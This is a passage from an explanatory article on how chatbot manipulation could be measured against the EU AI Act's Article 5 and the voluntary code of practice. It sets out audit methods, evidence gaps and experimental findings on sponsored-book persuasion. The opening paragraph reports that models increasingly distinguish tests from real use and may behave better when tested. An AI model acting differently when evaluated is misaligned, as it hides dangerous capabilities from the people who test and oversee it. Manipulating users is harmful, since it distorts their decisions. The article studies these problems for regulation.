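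A chatbot might also behave better when someone is testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. An operator could also recognise accounts that ask the same 200 questions every week. Auditors can vary the wording or ask real users to donate their conversations, though volunteers may not be typical users.

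### What EU law asks for

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only when the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

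Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess their most advanced models for four named risks, including "harmful manipulation". The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Akbulut and colleagues note that both the code and the EU's AI Act define manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

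| What Article 5 requires | Closest current measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A manipulative technique | Counts of tactics in replies | Misses the selective use of true facts |
| An impaired ability to decide | Tests of whether users notice a slant | People can miss a slant and still reason well |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Randomised experiments on choices | Show how many people changed their decision, but not which ones |
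| Significant harm | Analysis of real conversations | No control group |

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people chose sponsored books more than twice as often with the persuasive chatbot as with the neutral one. So more than half of the persuasion group's sponsored choices would not have happened with the neutral chatbot, but nobody can tell which ones. That uncertainty would matter more to a customer seeking compensation than to a regulator trying to stop the practice.

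Harm is the hardest part to prove. Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and fictional products. Serious harm occurs in real conversations, but without a control group, researchers can't easily show that the chatbot caused it. A regulator could combine both kinds of evidence to argue that a technique that works in experiments is likely to cause harm when millions of people encounter it. That argument might satisfy the "reasonably likely" wording, but current measures alone probably couldn't prove that a chatbot had already caused significant harm.

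Documents could be stronger evidence than statistics. A regulator with the power to demand an instruction like the one in the field experiment could read the operator's aim directly instead of inferring it from thousands of replies. An aim that exists only in the training data or reward signals would be harder to find.

The code is easier to satisfy with current methods because it requires developers to assess a risk rather than prove an offence. Human studies like DeepMind's, combined with realistic estimates of exposure, are a reasonable start. But neither the code's description of harmful manipulation nor Article 5 mentions how long a changed belief lasts, so a developer could study manipulation in detail without testing for lock-in.
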